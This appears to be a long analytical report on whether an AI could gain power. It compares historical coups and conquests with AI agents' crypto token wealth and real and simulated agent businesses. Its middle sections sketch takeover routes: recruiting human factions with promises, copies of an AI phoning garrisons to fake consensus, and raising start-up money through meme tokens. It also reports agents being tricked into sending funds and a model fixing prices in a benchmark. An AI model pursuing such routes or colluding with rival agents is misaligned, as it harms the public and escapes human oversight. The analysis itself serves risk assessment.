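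Poland's Solidarity, a trade union that became a national opposition movement, had about 10 million members in 1981, more than a quarter of the population. In December the army imposed martial law, arrested Solidarity's leaders and drove the movement underground. Solidarity formed a government only in 1989, after negotiating an election with the Communist authorities and after Moscow had made clear that it would not intervene. Covert American aid over the decade is estimated at about $20 million, less than a third of the peak value of the wallets linked to Truth Terminal and its creator.

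A movement with ten million members could not overcome an army that still obeyed its commanders. Protests worked faster in the Philippines in 2001, where President Joseph Estrada lost power after army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders, as the Institute for Advanced Study notes.

The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had money and weapons. President Putin said in June 2023 that the state had paid about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, for Wagner's wages and bonuses over the previous year. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men. That month, Wagner fighters occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow before Prigozhin agreed to a deal and called off the advance. He died in a plane crash two months later.

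NATO and Global Enduring Disorder's *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed* treats Wagner's march as a coup attempt, although Prigozhin said he only wanted to remove the defence leadership. Few soldiers tried to stop Wagner, but no major army unit joined it. Singh would expect undecided soldiers to wait like this until they could see who was winning. Wagner had also received its billion dollars from the government it was defying, which could stop paying.

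Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, had unusually devoted followers. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and perhaps 30,000 in Russia, and the highest estimates put its assets at around $1 billion. More than a thousand members left home to live in its communes, and many handed over their savings. In 1990 it ran 25 candidates for the Japanese parliament, all of whom lost. It later turned to mass murder, and after its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, the police arrested Asahara and most of the other leaders.

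Aum's 10,000 members in Japan were devoted, but they made up less than 0.01% of the population and didn't control the army or the police.

North Korean hackers have stolen large sums without giving their government control of another state. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that they stole about $2 billion in 2025. That is about 30 times the wallets' reported peak and ten times Somalia's annual military budget. The estimate uses the coins' value when they were stolen, and the hackers probably kept less after laundering. The thefts help a government under sanctions pay its bills. North Korea may not be trying to rule its neighbours, though, so this is weaker evidence than Wagner's failure.

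### The conquistadors

So far, groups without a strong position inside the state have done badly. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, draws on cases that seem to show the opposite. He argues against what he calls a simple model, in which an AI starts in a laboratory with very little money and so would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

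Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque took several ports around the Indian Ocean in roughly six years, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks technology helped the conquistadors win but was far from godlike. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords, and many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He sees conquest as largely diplomatic, a matter of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror has to offer a better "Schelling point" than his rivals, meaning an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The conqueror can start small, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. Singh describes coups in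 a similar way, except that the people to be convinced are officers rather than towns and nobles.

The obvious objection is that disease weakened the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the city fell, and an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor whose sons were fighting over the succession when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo predicted in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that he would find disease had mattered in Peru mostly by reducing the number of native troops and starting a civil war. But a civil war greatly helps an invader who needs allies. Afonso's campaigns answer the objection better, because disease gave the Portuguese no comparable help in Asia. However, he captured ports and sea routes, which is much less than ruling the societies inland.

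Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that small forces took over large societies. Kokotajlo himself says that 98% of Cortés's army was native. One participant in the discussion of his talk adds that many of the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and wanted help against the strongest power in the region. The Spanish then left most local rulers and tribute systems in place for years. On this view, a large Mexican coalition overthrew the Aztecs, and a small group of foreigners ended up in charge of it.

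Victories that depended on allies are less impressive militarily, but they are no more reassuring about AI. In a takeover without robots, an AI would also need human factions to fight for it, and each might believe it was using the AI against its rivals. The AI might not have to reward them in advance, because it could promise them what it would control only after winning. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 troops against perhaps 50,000, because the commander Mir Jafar had agreed to hold back his men in return for a promise of the throne, which Clive did not yet control.

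### The cases compared

| Case | Money | People | What they already held | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rabuka, Fiji, 1987 | No known funds beyond the army's own | About 10 soldiers in the raid | Third-highest position in the army, weapons, a public that expected a coup | Overthrew the government, then staged a second coup four months later |
| Junior officers, Japan, 1936 | No known funds beyond the army's own | More than 1,000 soldiers | Command of their units, some sympathy among senior officers | Failed after the emperor opposed them |
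| Solidarity, Poland, 1980–89 | Up to about $20 million in covert American aid, plus dues and donations | About 10 million members | Popular legitimacy, the ability to strike | Banned under martial law, led a government eight years later |
| Wagner Group, 2023 | About $1 billion from the state in a year | 25,000, by Prigozhin's claim | Heavy weapons and combat experience, but no authority over the regular army | Called off the march within about a day |
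| Aum Shinrikyo, to 1995 | Up to about $1 billion in assets | About 10,000 in Japan, perhaps 30,000 in Russia | Legal status as a religion | Won no seats, and police arrested its leaders |
| North Korea, 2025 | About $2 billion in stolen cryptocurrency | A state of about 26 million | Territory, an army, nuclear weapons | Gained no control over another state |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | Private backing, amount uncertain | About 500 Spaniards at first, later a mostly native army | Steel, horses, a claim to represent the Spanish king | Conquered the Aztec capital |

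How much money a plotter has doesn't predict whether the plot succeeds. Rabuka needed almost none of his own, while $1 billion a year was not enough for Prigozhin. As a rough guide, someone with high rank in a small state may need a few dozen active helpers and the passive acceptance of everyone else. These cases don't show how much money would be enough for an outsider.

These cases are also a biased sample. Cortés is famous because he won, and Wagner and Aum because they failed dramatically. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. People who gain power with money often do it quietly, by funding a party or buying a newspaper. Hardly anyone calls that a seizure of power, and leaving out such cases makes money look less useful than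 it is.

The coup lists are better because their compilers looked for failures as well as successes. But Albrecht and colleagues relied heavily on newspaper archives and dropped some reported coups for lack of sources. A failed plot that never reached the papers is more likely to be missing than a coup that changed the government, so the true success rate is probably lower than the published rates.

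### How well the comparison fits an AI

An AI acting for itself would start with fewer resources than the weakest plotters in the coup data. A sergeant has a rifle, a uniform and friends who trust him, and coups led from the lower ranks still fail more than 70% of the time. An AI with a large crypto balance would be more like Aum Shinrikyo, which had money but did not command an army, than like Sitiveni Rabuka, who used Fijian soldiers to seize power in 1987. It would be closer to Rabuka's position if people had already put it in charge of an army's communications, as in the AI-enabled coups that Tom Davidson and his co-authors describe.

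An AI would have some advantages over a human plotter. It could give much of the planning to copies of itself, whereas anyone a human plotter recruits might inform on him. It could also work in many places at once. Hale says the size and dispersion of Turkey's armed forces make it hard to organise a coup without the top commanders. Copies of an AI could call every garrison in one evening, find out which officers were wavering and tell each of them that the others had already joined. If Singh is right that soldiers act on what they expect to happen, this ability would be powerful, and it would take few resources.

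The officers would still have to believe the calls. They could check by telephoning one another, asking for an order in person or turning on the television. Turkey's plotters failed even though they controlled a major station. If an officer suspected that the callers were all copies of the same system, a thousand of them vouching for one another would do little to convince him. He would also have to believe that his colleagues were ready to obey an AI, which is much less plausible than their obeying a general. The AI could use a general as a front, but it would then have to control him after he had won.

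A successful coup also requires much less than a takeover would. It involves only one country, and Singh counts it as successful if those who seize power hold it for a week, while Albrecht and colleagues require ten days. Lasting control is harder, and the military regimes that followed Turkey's successful coups all eventually handed power back to civilians.

A failed attempt usually ends a human plotter's chances of taking power. Colonel Talat Aydemir tried to seize power in Turkey in 1962 and again in 1963, and the state executed him in 1964. An AI with copies running elsewhere could survive a failed attempt and learn from it, although governments would learn from it too.

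## Agent tokens: reported wealth, sale value and the collapse of 2025

Money alone did little for Yevgeny Prigozhin or Aum Shinrikyo, so wealth alone would not bring an AI close to power. But an AI could use money to pay for helpers and computers, so it matters how much any AI has actually had. The best-known fortunes that journalists have attributed to AI agents consist mostly of crypto tokens, and their reported size depends heavily on the day someone checked the price.

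### How Truth Terminal became rich on paper

Truth Terminal's personality was partly an accident. According to Pirate Wires, Andy Ayrey noticed that two AIs in conversation had come up with a catchy meme about a notorious obscene image from the early web. He then trained a model on his own conversations with Claude, to make a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude forever. A mistake in his code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests, and the model turned out crude and attention-seeking rather than curious and reflective as he had wanted.

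When Marc Andreessen offered the bot a grant, it posted a budget that, according to the Daily Dot, included a better processor, $10,000–15,000 for further training, $20,000–30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen's $50,000 arrived in July 2024 as about 0.87 bitcoin. Whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what the money bought, apart from the $1,000 image generator.

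A user of Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token, later created GOAT, which Truth Terminal then adopted, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* lists a low of $0.0000195 on 10 October 2024, when all one billion tokens together were worth less than $20,000, and a high of $1.36 on 17 November, a roughly 70,000-fold rise in 38 days.

Truth Terminal's own share of GOAT hardly changed during the boom. In October the newsletter amistrongeryet put the bot's holding at about $300,000 of GOAT, when the token's market capitalization was $150 million. That is about 0.2% of the supply, the same share as in Lazar's later count, so the gain came from the rising price, not from trading skill. At the November peak, the 1.93 million tokens Lazar counted would have been worth only about $2.6 million.

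Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, released a video on 22 October titled *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024). One speaker marvels that a coin with no underlying value had gone from nothing to $300 million in four days, and agrees that an AI bot's marketing was entirely responsible. This overstates the bot's role, since a gift from a famous investor drew much of the attention it received. At a $300 million valuation, the bot's 0.2% of GOAT was worth about $580,000.

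GOAT therefore accounts for only a small part of the $66 million peak that dev.by reported for wallets linked to the bot and to Ayrey. Press reports at one point valued the bot's wallet at about $40 million, of which only about $1.5 million was GOAT. Most of the rest was in hundreds of other tokens that strangers had sent unsolicited. GOAT's price had jumped when Truth Terminal endorsed it, so the senders had reason to hope that a mention would raise the price of their tokens too.

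Gifts like these can be worth a huge amount on paper and cost the giver almost nothing. Suppose someone issues a billion tokens, sends 100 million of them to a famous bot and sells 1,000 to a friend for $10. The latest price is one cent, so the bot's gift is worth $1 million on paper, although only $10 has changed hands. Many of the tokens in the wallet had real markets, but adding up hundreds of holdings at their latest prices could easily give a total higher than anyone could have sold them for.

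Ayrey controlled the wallet and approved the bot's posts. Truth Terminal could not have sold any of these tokens without him.

There seems to be no public account of how many tokens Ayrey sold or what he did with the proceeds, so we don't know how much money the $66 million actually produced. GOAT traded at about 1.4 cents in the second half of 2026, 99% below its peak. If the bot still had all 1.93 million of its GOAT tokens, they would be worth about $27,000, roughly half of what Andreessen originally gave it.

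### The collapse of the agent-token market

Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* dates the boom in agent tokens to GOAT's launch. Three months later these tokens had a combined market capitalization of about $20 billion, which Blockworks found remarkable because most of the agents' usefulness was still only promised. The total peaked on 6 January 2025 and fell 43.5%, to $11.3 billion, within about a week.

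Agent tokens fell much more than cryptocurrency generally. ForkLog's *AI-agent token market cap drops nearly 17%* reports that they lost 16.6% in a single day that month, while the whole crypto market lost 6%. The decline continued, and BeInCrypto later reported a total market cap below $5 billion.

| Date | Total market capitalization | Who compiled the list | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
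| 6 January 2025 | about $20 billion | cookie.fun | Blockworks |
| About a week later | $11.3 billion | cookie.fun | Blockworks |
| Mid-January 2025 | about $11.4 billion | CoinGecko | ForkLog |
| Later in the slump | below $5 billion | CoinGecko | BeInCrypto |
| July 2026 | $2.79 billion | CoinGecko | CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap* |
| 6 September 2026 | $3.12 billion | CoinGecko | CoinGecko's *Førende AI Agents-coins efter markedsværdi* |

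The last row is 84% lower than the first, but the two lists don't contain the same tokens. In January 2025 the largest token on CoinGecko's list was the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's, worth just over $3 billion. It isn't among the top three that Blockworks reported using cookie.fun's data, so cookie.fun evidently left it out. The near-identical totals for mid-January are therefore partly a coincidence. CoinGecko's list had fallen 30% in the week before ForkLog's report, which implies a total of about $16 billion at the start of that week. The fall from that total to September 2026 is 81%.

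The tokens that took part in the boom did worse than the total suggests, because more than a third of the September 2026 total comes from Venice Token and Kite, which launched after the January 2025 peak. The token of Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents, was worth $2.3 billion in mid-January 2025, $999 million by July 2025 according to CoinMarketCap's *Top AI Agents Tokens by Market Capitalization*, and $453 million by September 2026. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's token lost 87% over the whole period.

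Few of the large tokens on the list belong to individual agents. The four largest belong to platforms and networks and account for 63% of the September total. aixbt, one of the best-known single bots, has a token worth $22 million. GOAT, the token that started the boom, has a market capitalization of about $14 million, which would put it in the top 30. It isn't among the 100 largest tokens on the list, apparently because CoinGecko files it under another heading.

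### AI tokens are a wider category

News reports often quote much larger figures for "AI tokens". This category includes tokens used to pay for computing or access to AI models, and the projects behind them may have nothing to do with agents. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* calls them AI service tokens and estimates that AI and computing tokens together make up 1–2% of the crypto market.

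AI tokens as a whole peaked at about $70 billion in December 2024. By the end of 2025 they had fallen to $16.8 billion, according to ForkLog's *AI Token Market Cap Plummets by 75% Over the Year*. That figure came from CoinMarketCap. CoinGecko's was higher, so the $26.2 billion in its *Top Artificial Intelligence (AI) Coins by Market Cap* for September 2026 should not be read as a $9 billion recovery. On CoinGecko's figures, agent tokens were worth about an eighth as much as all AI tokens that month.

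### The fall of ai16z

ai16z was one of the stars of the boom. It was the token of an investment fund that an AI agent was supposed to run, and its name was a joke about Andreessen's firm. In mid-January 2025, after losing more than half its value in a week, it was still worth $1.08 billion. The project later renamed itself ElizaOS and converted the old tokens into new ones called ELIZAOS, which makes its losses easy to exaggerate.

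In July 2025 there were about 1.1 billion ai16z tokens, at 14.9 cents each. In September 2026 there were about 9.5 billion ELIZAOS tokens, of which about 7.5 billion were in circulation, at less than two hundredths of a cent each. The price per token fell 99.9%, but each new token represents a smaller share of the project than an old one did, because there are so many more of them.

Market capitalization avoids that problem, and it fell from $164 million to $1.3 million, or 99.2%. But it understates the original investors' losses if some of the new tokens went to people who had never held the old ones, because it counts those tokens as though the original investors owned them. Someone who held $1,000 of ai16z in July 2025 would have about $8 left if the original investors received every ELIZAOS now in circulation, and about $1.20 if they received one new token for each old one. Either way,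 the loss is more than 99%.

### How much of this the agents owned

People own most of these tokens, so the agents' holdings are worth much less than the total. Lobstar Wilde, the trading bot that gave away its tokens by mistake, had about 5% of LOBSTAR. If the agents behind every token had owned the same share, they would have had $1 billion between them on 6 January 2025, about what the Russian state paid Wagner's fighters in a year. If they had each owned 0.2%, as Truth Terminal did, they would have had $40 million.

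By September 2026 the same shares would have come to $156 million and $6 million. Even the larger figure is less than Somalia spends on its military each year. Both figures are too high, because most of the market consists of platform tokens that no agent has a claim to.

On the same figures, if the owners of the wallets linked to Truth Terminal had sold nothing and the contents had fallen in line with the whole agent-token market, the $66 million would now be roughly $10 million. If the contents had all fallen as far as GOAT, it would be less than $700,000. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because the wallets held mostly small tokens that strangers were trying to promote.

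### Why a large holding sells for less than its price

The pools in which small tokens trade also put a ceiling on what a holder can collect. Someone who sells *s* tokens into a constant-product pool of *x* tokens gets *x*/(*x* + *s*) of their paper value, before fees. If the pool also holds *y* dollars' worth of an established currency, the price of one token is *p* = *y*/*x*, and the seller receives

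$$ps\cdot\frac{x}{x+s}=\frac{ys}{x+s}$$

However many tokens someone sells, the proceeds stay below *y*, because the pool has no other money.

The sale also lowers the price for whoever comes next. The pool now contains more tokens and fewer dollars, and the new price is

$$\frac{p}{(1+s/x)^2}$$

Truth Terminal's GOAT holding was small enough, relative to the token's trading pools, that it could have sold for close to its paper value. In April 2026 GOAT's market capitalization was $18.9 million, and CoinMarketCap put its liquidity, the total contents of its trading pools, at 7.6% of that, or about $1.4 million. If these pools worked as a single constant-product pool, half of that value would be in GOAT and half in other currencies, or about 38 million GOAT and $720,000. Truth Terminal's 1.93 million GOAT, worth $36,000 on paper, would have sold for about 95% of that amount, which supports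 Lazar's guess that the bot could have cashed in most of its holding.

Together, however, the holders had about 960 million GOAT outside the pools, worth $18 million on paper. The pools could have paid out at most $720,000 for them, or 4 cents on the dollar. The holders would have received more in total because GOAT also trades on ordinary exchanges, where buyers post offers. But those buyers would probably have lowered or withdrawn their offers if everyone had started selling.

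### What Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold for

The Lobstar Wilde case gives a rare chance to compare a paper value with an actual sale. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created the bot and gave it a wallet containing $50,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the bot's task was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers issued the LOBSTAR token and arranged for the bot to receive a fee from every trade.

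Pash explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, on his newsletter pashpashpash. The bot often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged for money. A software error then made its session unusable. Pash started a new one, in which the bot could read its old messages but had no record of the tokens it already held. When a man on X asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus, the bot bought about that much LOBSTAR and checked its balance. It treated the whole balance of 52 million tokens as the new purchase and sent them all.

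The accident is good evidence that Lobstar Wilde, unlike Truth Terminal, could move its money without anyone's approval. However, CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent 'Lobstar' gives away meme tokens after social media request* raises the possibility that the episode was a publicity stunt in which the bot followed a human script. If so, it is much weaker evidence of the bot's independence, though the sale of the tokens would still be informative.

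Reports of the gift's value vary widely. The bot put it at a quarter of a million dollars in a post, and ForkLog used the same figure. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives $441,000. The price was changing so quickly that both figures could be accurate. Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, describes a later rally from $0.0038 to $0.011 per token. The gift would have been worth about $200,000 at the lower price and $577,000 at the higher one.

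The recipient sold within about fifteen minutes. SolanaFloor says that he reportedly sold everything for around $40,000, while Le puts the proceeds at about $50,000. CryptoRank gives the token's liquidity at the time as $300,000. Assuming that half of this was an established currency, the pool had $150,000 to pay out. The formula then gives these results for a sale of the whole gift:

| Paper value of the gift | Proceeds by the formula | LOBSTAR's market capitalization after the sale, by the formula |
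| --- | --- | --- |
| $250,000 | about $94,000 | about $670,000 |
| $441,780 | about $112,000 | about $540,000 |

The last column agrees well with HodlFM (2026), which reported that the sale cut the token's market capitalization to around $600,000. But the formula gives proceeds about twice what the press reported. To get $40,000 for the whole gift, the recipient would have had to sell into a pool with less than $50,000 to pay out, about a third of what CryptoRank's figure implies.

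He may have kept some of the tokens, or the press may have counted only part of what he sold. Other holders who saw the transfer on X may also have sold before him and taken some of the pool's money. Without a full list of the trades, the case is best treated as an illustration. The reported proceeds were 9–16% of the paper value and the formula gives 25–38%, so by either figure the gift was worth much less than the value reported in headlines.

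For the same reason, Pash's title exaggerates Lobstar Wilde's loss. The bot gave away tokens with a paper value of about $450,000, but it could not have sold them all at once for close to that much.

Waiting could have brought the seller more money, but only for a short time. During the rebound, SolanaFloor valued the same tokens at almost $550,000 on paper. By June 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price* showed the token 98% below its peak of 23 February, with a market capitalization of $323,000. The 52 million tokens were then worth about $17,000, less than the man had received by selling immediately at a terrible price.

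### Whether the remaining money matters

If Ayrey had sold the contents of the linked wallets, worth $66 million on paper, at Lobstar Wilde's reported discount, he would have received $6–11 million in cash. Even the low end of that range could pay 600 people $10,000 each for a year. The money would have come from posting jokes, which costs very little with a language model. An AI looking for start-up money would have good reason to try something similar, and the collapse of GOAT would not matter to it if it had already sold.

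Neither bot seems to have tried to collect as much cash as possible, so their results are a poor guide to what a more calculating AI could do. Truth Terminal couldn't sell by itself, and Lobstar Wilde was giving tokens away for fun. An AI trying to make money would probably sell early and in small amounts. New windfalls are also still possible after the 2025 crash, since the LOBSTAR craze came more than a year after the market peaked.

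But the two bots that became famous for this strategy are unrepresentative. CoinGecko's list of agent tokens had 659 entries in September 2026, and the hundredth-largest had a market capitalization of about $700,000. An agent with 5% of that token would have $35,000 on paper, and the same share of most other tokens on the list would be worth less. The list also leaves out tokens that attracted too little interest for CoinGecko to track. Posting jokes takes a bot little effort, so many bots do it, and very few attract a supporter like Marc Andreessen.

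The bots also had human help, including $50,000 each from Andreessen and Pash and months of Ayrey's work on Truth Terminal. A token like GOAT earns nothing, so any cash one holder takes out comes from other traders. Most of those who bought near the peak have lost nearly all the money they put in. An AI could keep making money this way only as long as it found more people willing to lose theirs.

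An AI that sold its tokens would also lose some of its supporters. People who hold the token want the price to go up, and a large sale would push it down and suggest that the AI expected it to fall further. Truth Terminal's holding of GOAT was small enough to sell without much effect on the market, but buyers might still have taken the news badly. The bot might therefore have struggled to get the money and keep the goodwill of its richest followers.

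Trading fees avoid this conflict because Lobstar Wilde could collect them without selling its tokens, and it earned more when people argued about it. Pash says the wallet held $50,000 three days before the accident and over $300,000 by the end of the day it happened. Some of the increase may have come from more gifts of tokens, but LOBSTAR's trading volume was about $42 million in 24 hours, so fees of 0.6% would be enough to explain all of it. The bot used the money to pay strangers $500 each to run errands.

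The fees depended on continued trading. By June 2026 the daily volume was about $57,000, roughly 1/740 of its level at the height of the craze. At the same 0.6%, the bot would have earned about $340 a day. That might cover one bot's computing costs, but it would not pay for even one errand a day at Lobstar Wilde's rates.

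## What AI agents earn in real trials and controlled tests

Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde got most of their money because people found them entertaining. Few agents will become famous, but any agent can try running a shop, trading or freelancing. Petersson (2025) points out in *Vending-Bench* that an AI would need to acquire capital in many of the scenarios people worry about. His start-up, Andon Labs, has since put AI agents in charge of several real businesses. These agents have mostly lost money, although similar ones do well in simulations.

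### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, named Claudius, chose stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The Decoder reports that the experiment lasted a month.

Claudius lost money, partly because it missed easy profits. Anthropic reports that a customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

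Later in 2025, the two companies gave Claudius newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, along with better tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare and that the business expanded to New York and London. The sums were still small. In one message, "Seymour Cash", a second AI that managed Claudius, gave revenue for the quarter so far as $2,649, against a target of $15,000, but miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.

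Better models probably helped, but so did the other changes. Anthropic says one of the most useful was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Seymour Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

People did a lot of the work of running the vending machine in Anthropic's office, although *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original idea as letting an agent run a business with no human input. Andon Labs stocked the shelves and, in the first phase, played the wholesaler without telling the agent, Claudius. Even in the second phase, Claudius could pay for things only through a person. By August 2025 there were seven such machines in the offices of AI and related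 companies, and Andon Labs charged the agents a fee for physical help, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The fee makes the agents' accounts more realistic, but people who work on AI are unusually keen to buy from an AI agent.

They are also unusually keen to trick it, and Claudius was easy to trick. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Strangers have taken much more from agents that hold cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that an attacker made the bot aixbt send him about $100,000. Unlike some mistaken bank payments, blockchain transfers can't be reversed.

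### A shop that pays rent

Claudius worked from an office lunchroom, but in April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a proper shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account and told Luna to turn it into a profitable business. Luna orders products, sets prices and directs three employees. In August, Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to a post by Andon Labs in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*.

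After about five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the AI.

The full loss must have been more than $40,000. The account started with $100,000, received $20,000 and ended with $60,000, so it paid out $60,000. Five months' rent would be $37,500 and the AI bill was $20,000. If the account had covered both, only $2,500 would have been left for stock, furniture and three people's wages. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some costs separately, most likely the AI bill. That might also explain why Entrepreneur reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, since $40,000 plus the AI bill is $60,000.

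Luna's stated target, reported by Sherwood News, was an average profit margin in the mid-30s. At 35%, sales of $20,000 would leave $7,000 after paying for the stock, so Luna would have earned about 35 cents for each dollar spent on computing, even without paying rent or wages. To cover both the rent and the cost of the AI, the shop would need sales of almost $33,000 a month, compared with its recent sales of about $4,000 a month.

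A human manager might have lost money too, since the rent is high and many new shops do badly in their first months. Without a similar shop run by a person, it is hard to tell how much of the loss Luna caused. Luna clearly caused some of it, because it charges $48 for a book that normally costs $25 and once approved so much time off that the shop had to close. But human help may hide some of Luna's mistakes. One employee told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as though he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law.

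Andon Labs' café in Stockholm did better at first. An agent based on Google's Gemini runs the café, except for making and serving the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of over $4,000 in the first 14 days. Nearly a third of this came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, or about $3.17 for each coffee the café still had to make. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Both buyers may have been paying for a link with an AI café as much as for coffee or cake, which would make this income more like Lobstar Wilde's than an ordinary café's.

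Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* later reported total sales of just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 remaining. Some of the money spent may have gone to a $13,000 deposit on the premises, which the café could get back, so the falling balance probably overstates the loss.

### Donations and trading

Asking for donations avoids most of the costs of running a shop. In spring 2025 the non-profit Sage asked a group of agents in its AI Village experiment, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. The agents raised about $2,000 in 30 days, mostly for Helen Keller International. Sage supplied the computers and the models, and the public could watch the agents and send them advice.

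The money went to the charities, so the agents never controlled it. Donors may also have been more willing to give to a well-known charity than to an AI. An agent raising money for itself would have to say so or lie, so $2,000 is probably more than these agents could have honestly raised for their own use.

Trading is more relevant to a takeover than running a shop, because it needs no premises, stock or staff. An AI that could reliably make money from $10,000 could use the same method on larger sums, at least until its trades began to move prices. In October 2025 a company called Nof1 started Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%. Altogether, the models turned $60,000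 into about $43,000.

Qwen's gain doesn't show that it was good at trading. The models made risky bets over a short period, and the best of six traders would often make money even if all of them were guessing. The losses are weak evidence for the same reason, but they do reflect real competition. Other traders, many using specialised software, are trying to profit from the same price movements, and an agent has to beat them by enough to cover its trading fees.

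### Agents that must pay their own bills

An agent that covers its own computing costs could keep running without a sponsor. None of the trials above required this, because a company paid for the models regardless of how the agent performed. Andon Market would have fallen far short of covering its computing costs.

Some developers do impose such a rule. Automaton, open-source software that Conway Research released in early 2026, gives an agent a crypto wallet that must pay for its servers and AI models. If the money runs out, the agent stops. There seem to be no independently checked accounts of how many of these agents have made a profit. Such accounts would have to separate customer revenue from money that the owner or curious strangers put in the wallet, because a token craze could keep a useless agent running for years.

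More evidence should come soon. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses for its own businesses. Pion gives agents access to email, phones and banking. If thousands of people let agents run businesses, the results will be informative as long as someone counts failures as well as successes.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

Real shops are slow and expensive to study, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine, and scores the model by the money in its account after a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat the model or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

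In Petersson's original version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and sometimes it went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The best models now keep going for the whole year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in November 2026, with $16,484, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with $15,515.

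These are large returns on $500, but a vending machine is a small business. It would take about 12,500 machines as profitable as Gemini's to match Somalia's annual military budget. The simulated agent restocks its machine from the storeroom with a software command, but refilling 12,500 real machines would take many people.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year. Gemini's score is about a quarter of that. The estimate doesn't come from a person playing, so it is better evidence that the models could still improve than that an ordinary shopkeeper would beat them.

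Competition makes the business less profitable. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average results for three models that competed with one another:

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance against the other two | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
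| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, avoided some of this competition by proposing or joining a price-fixing agreement in all six of its arena games. Price-fixing is illegal in the real world, and a rival or customer could report it.

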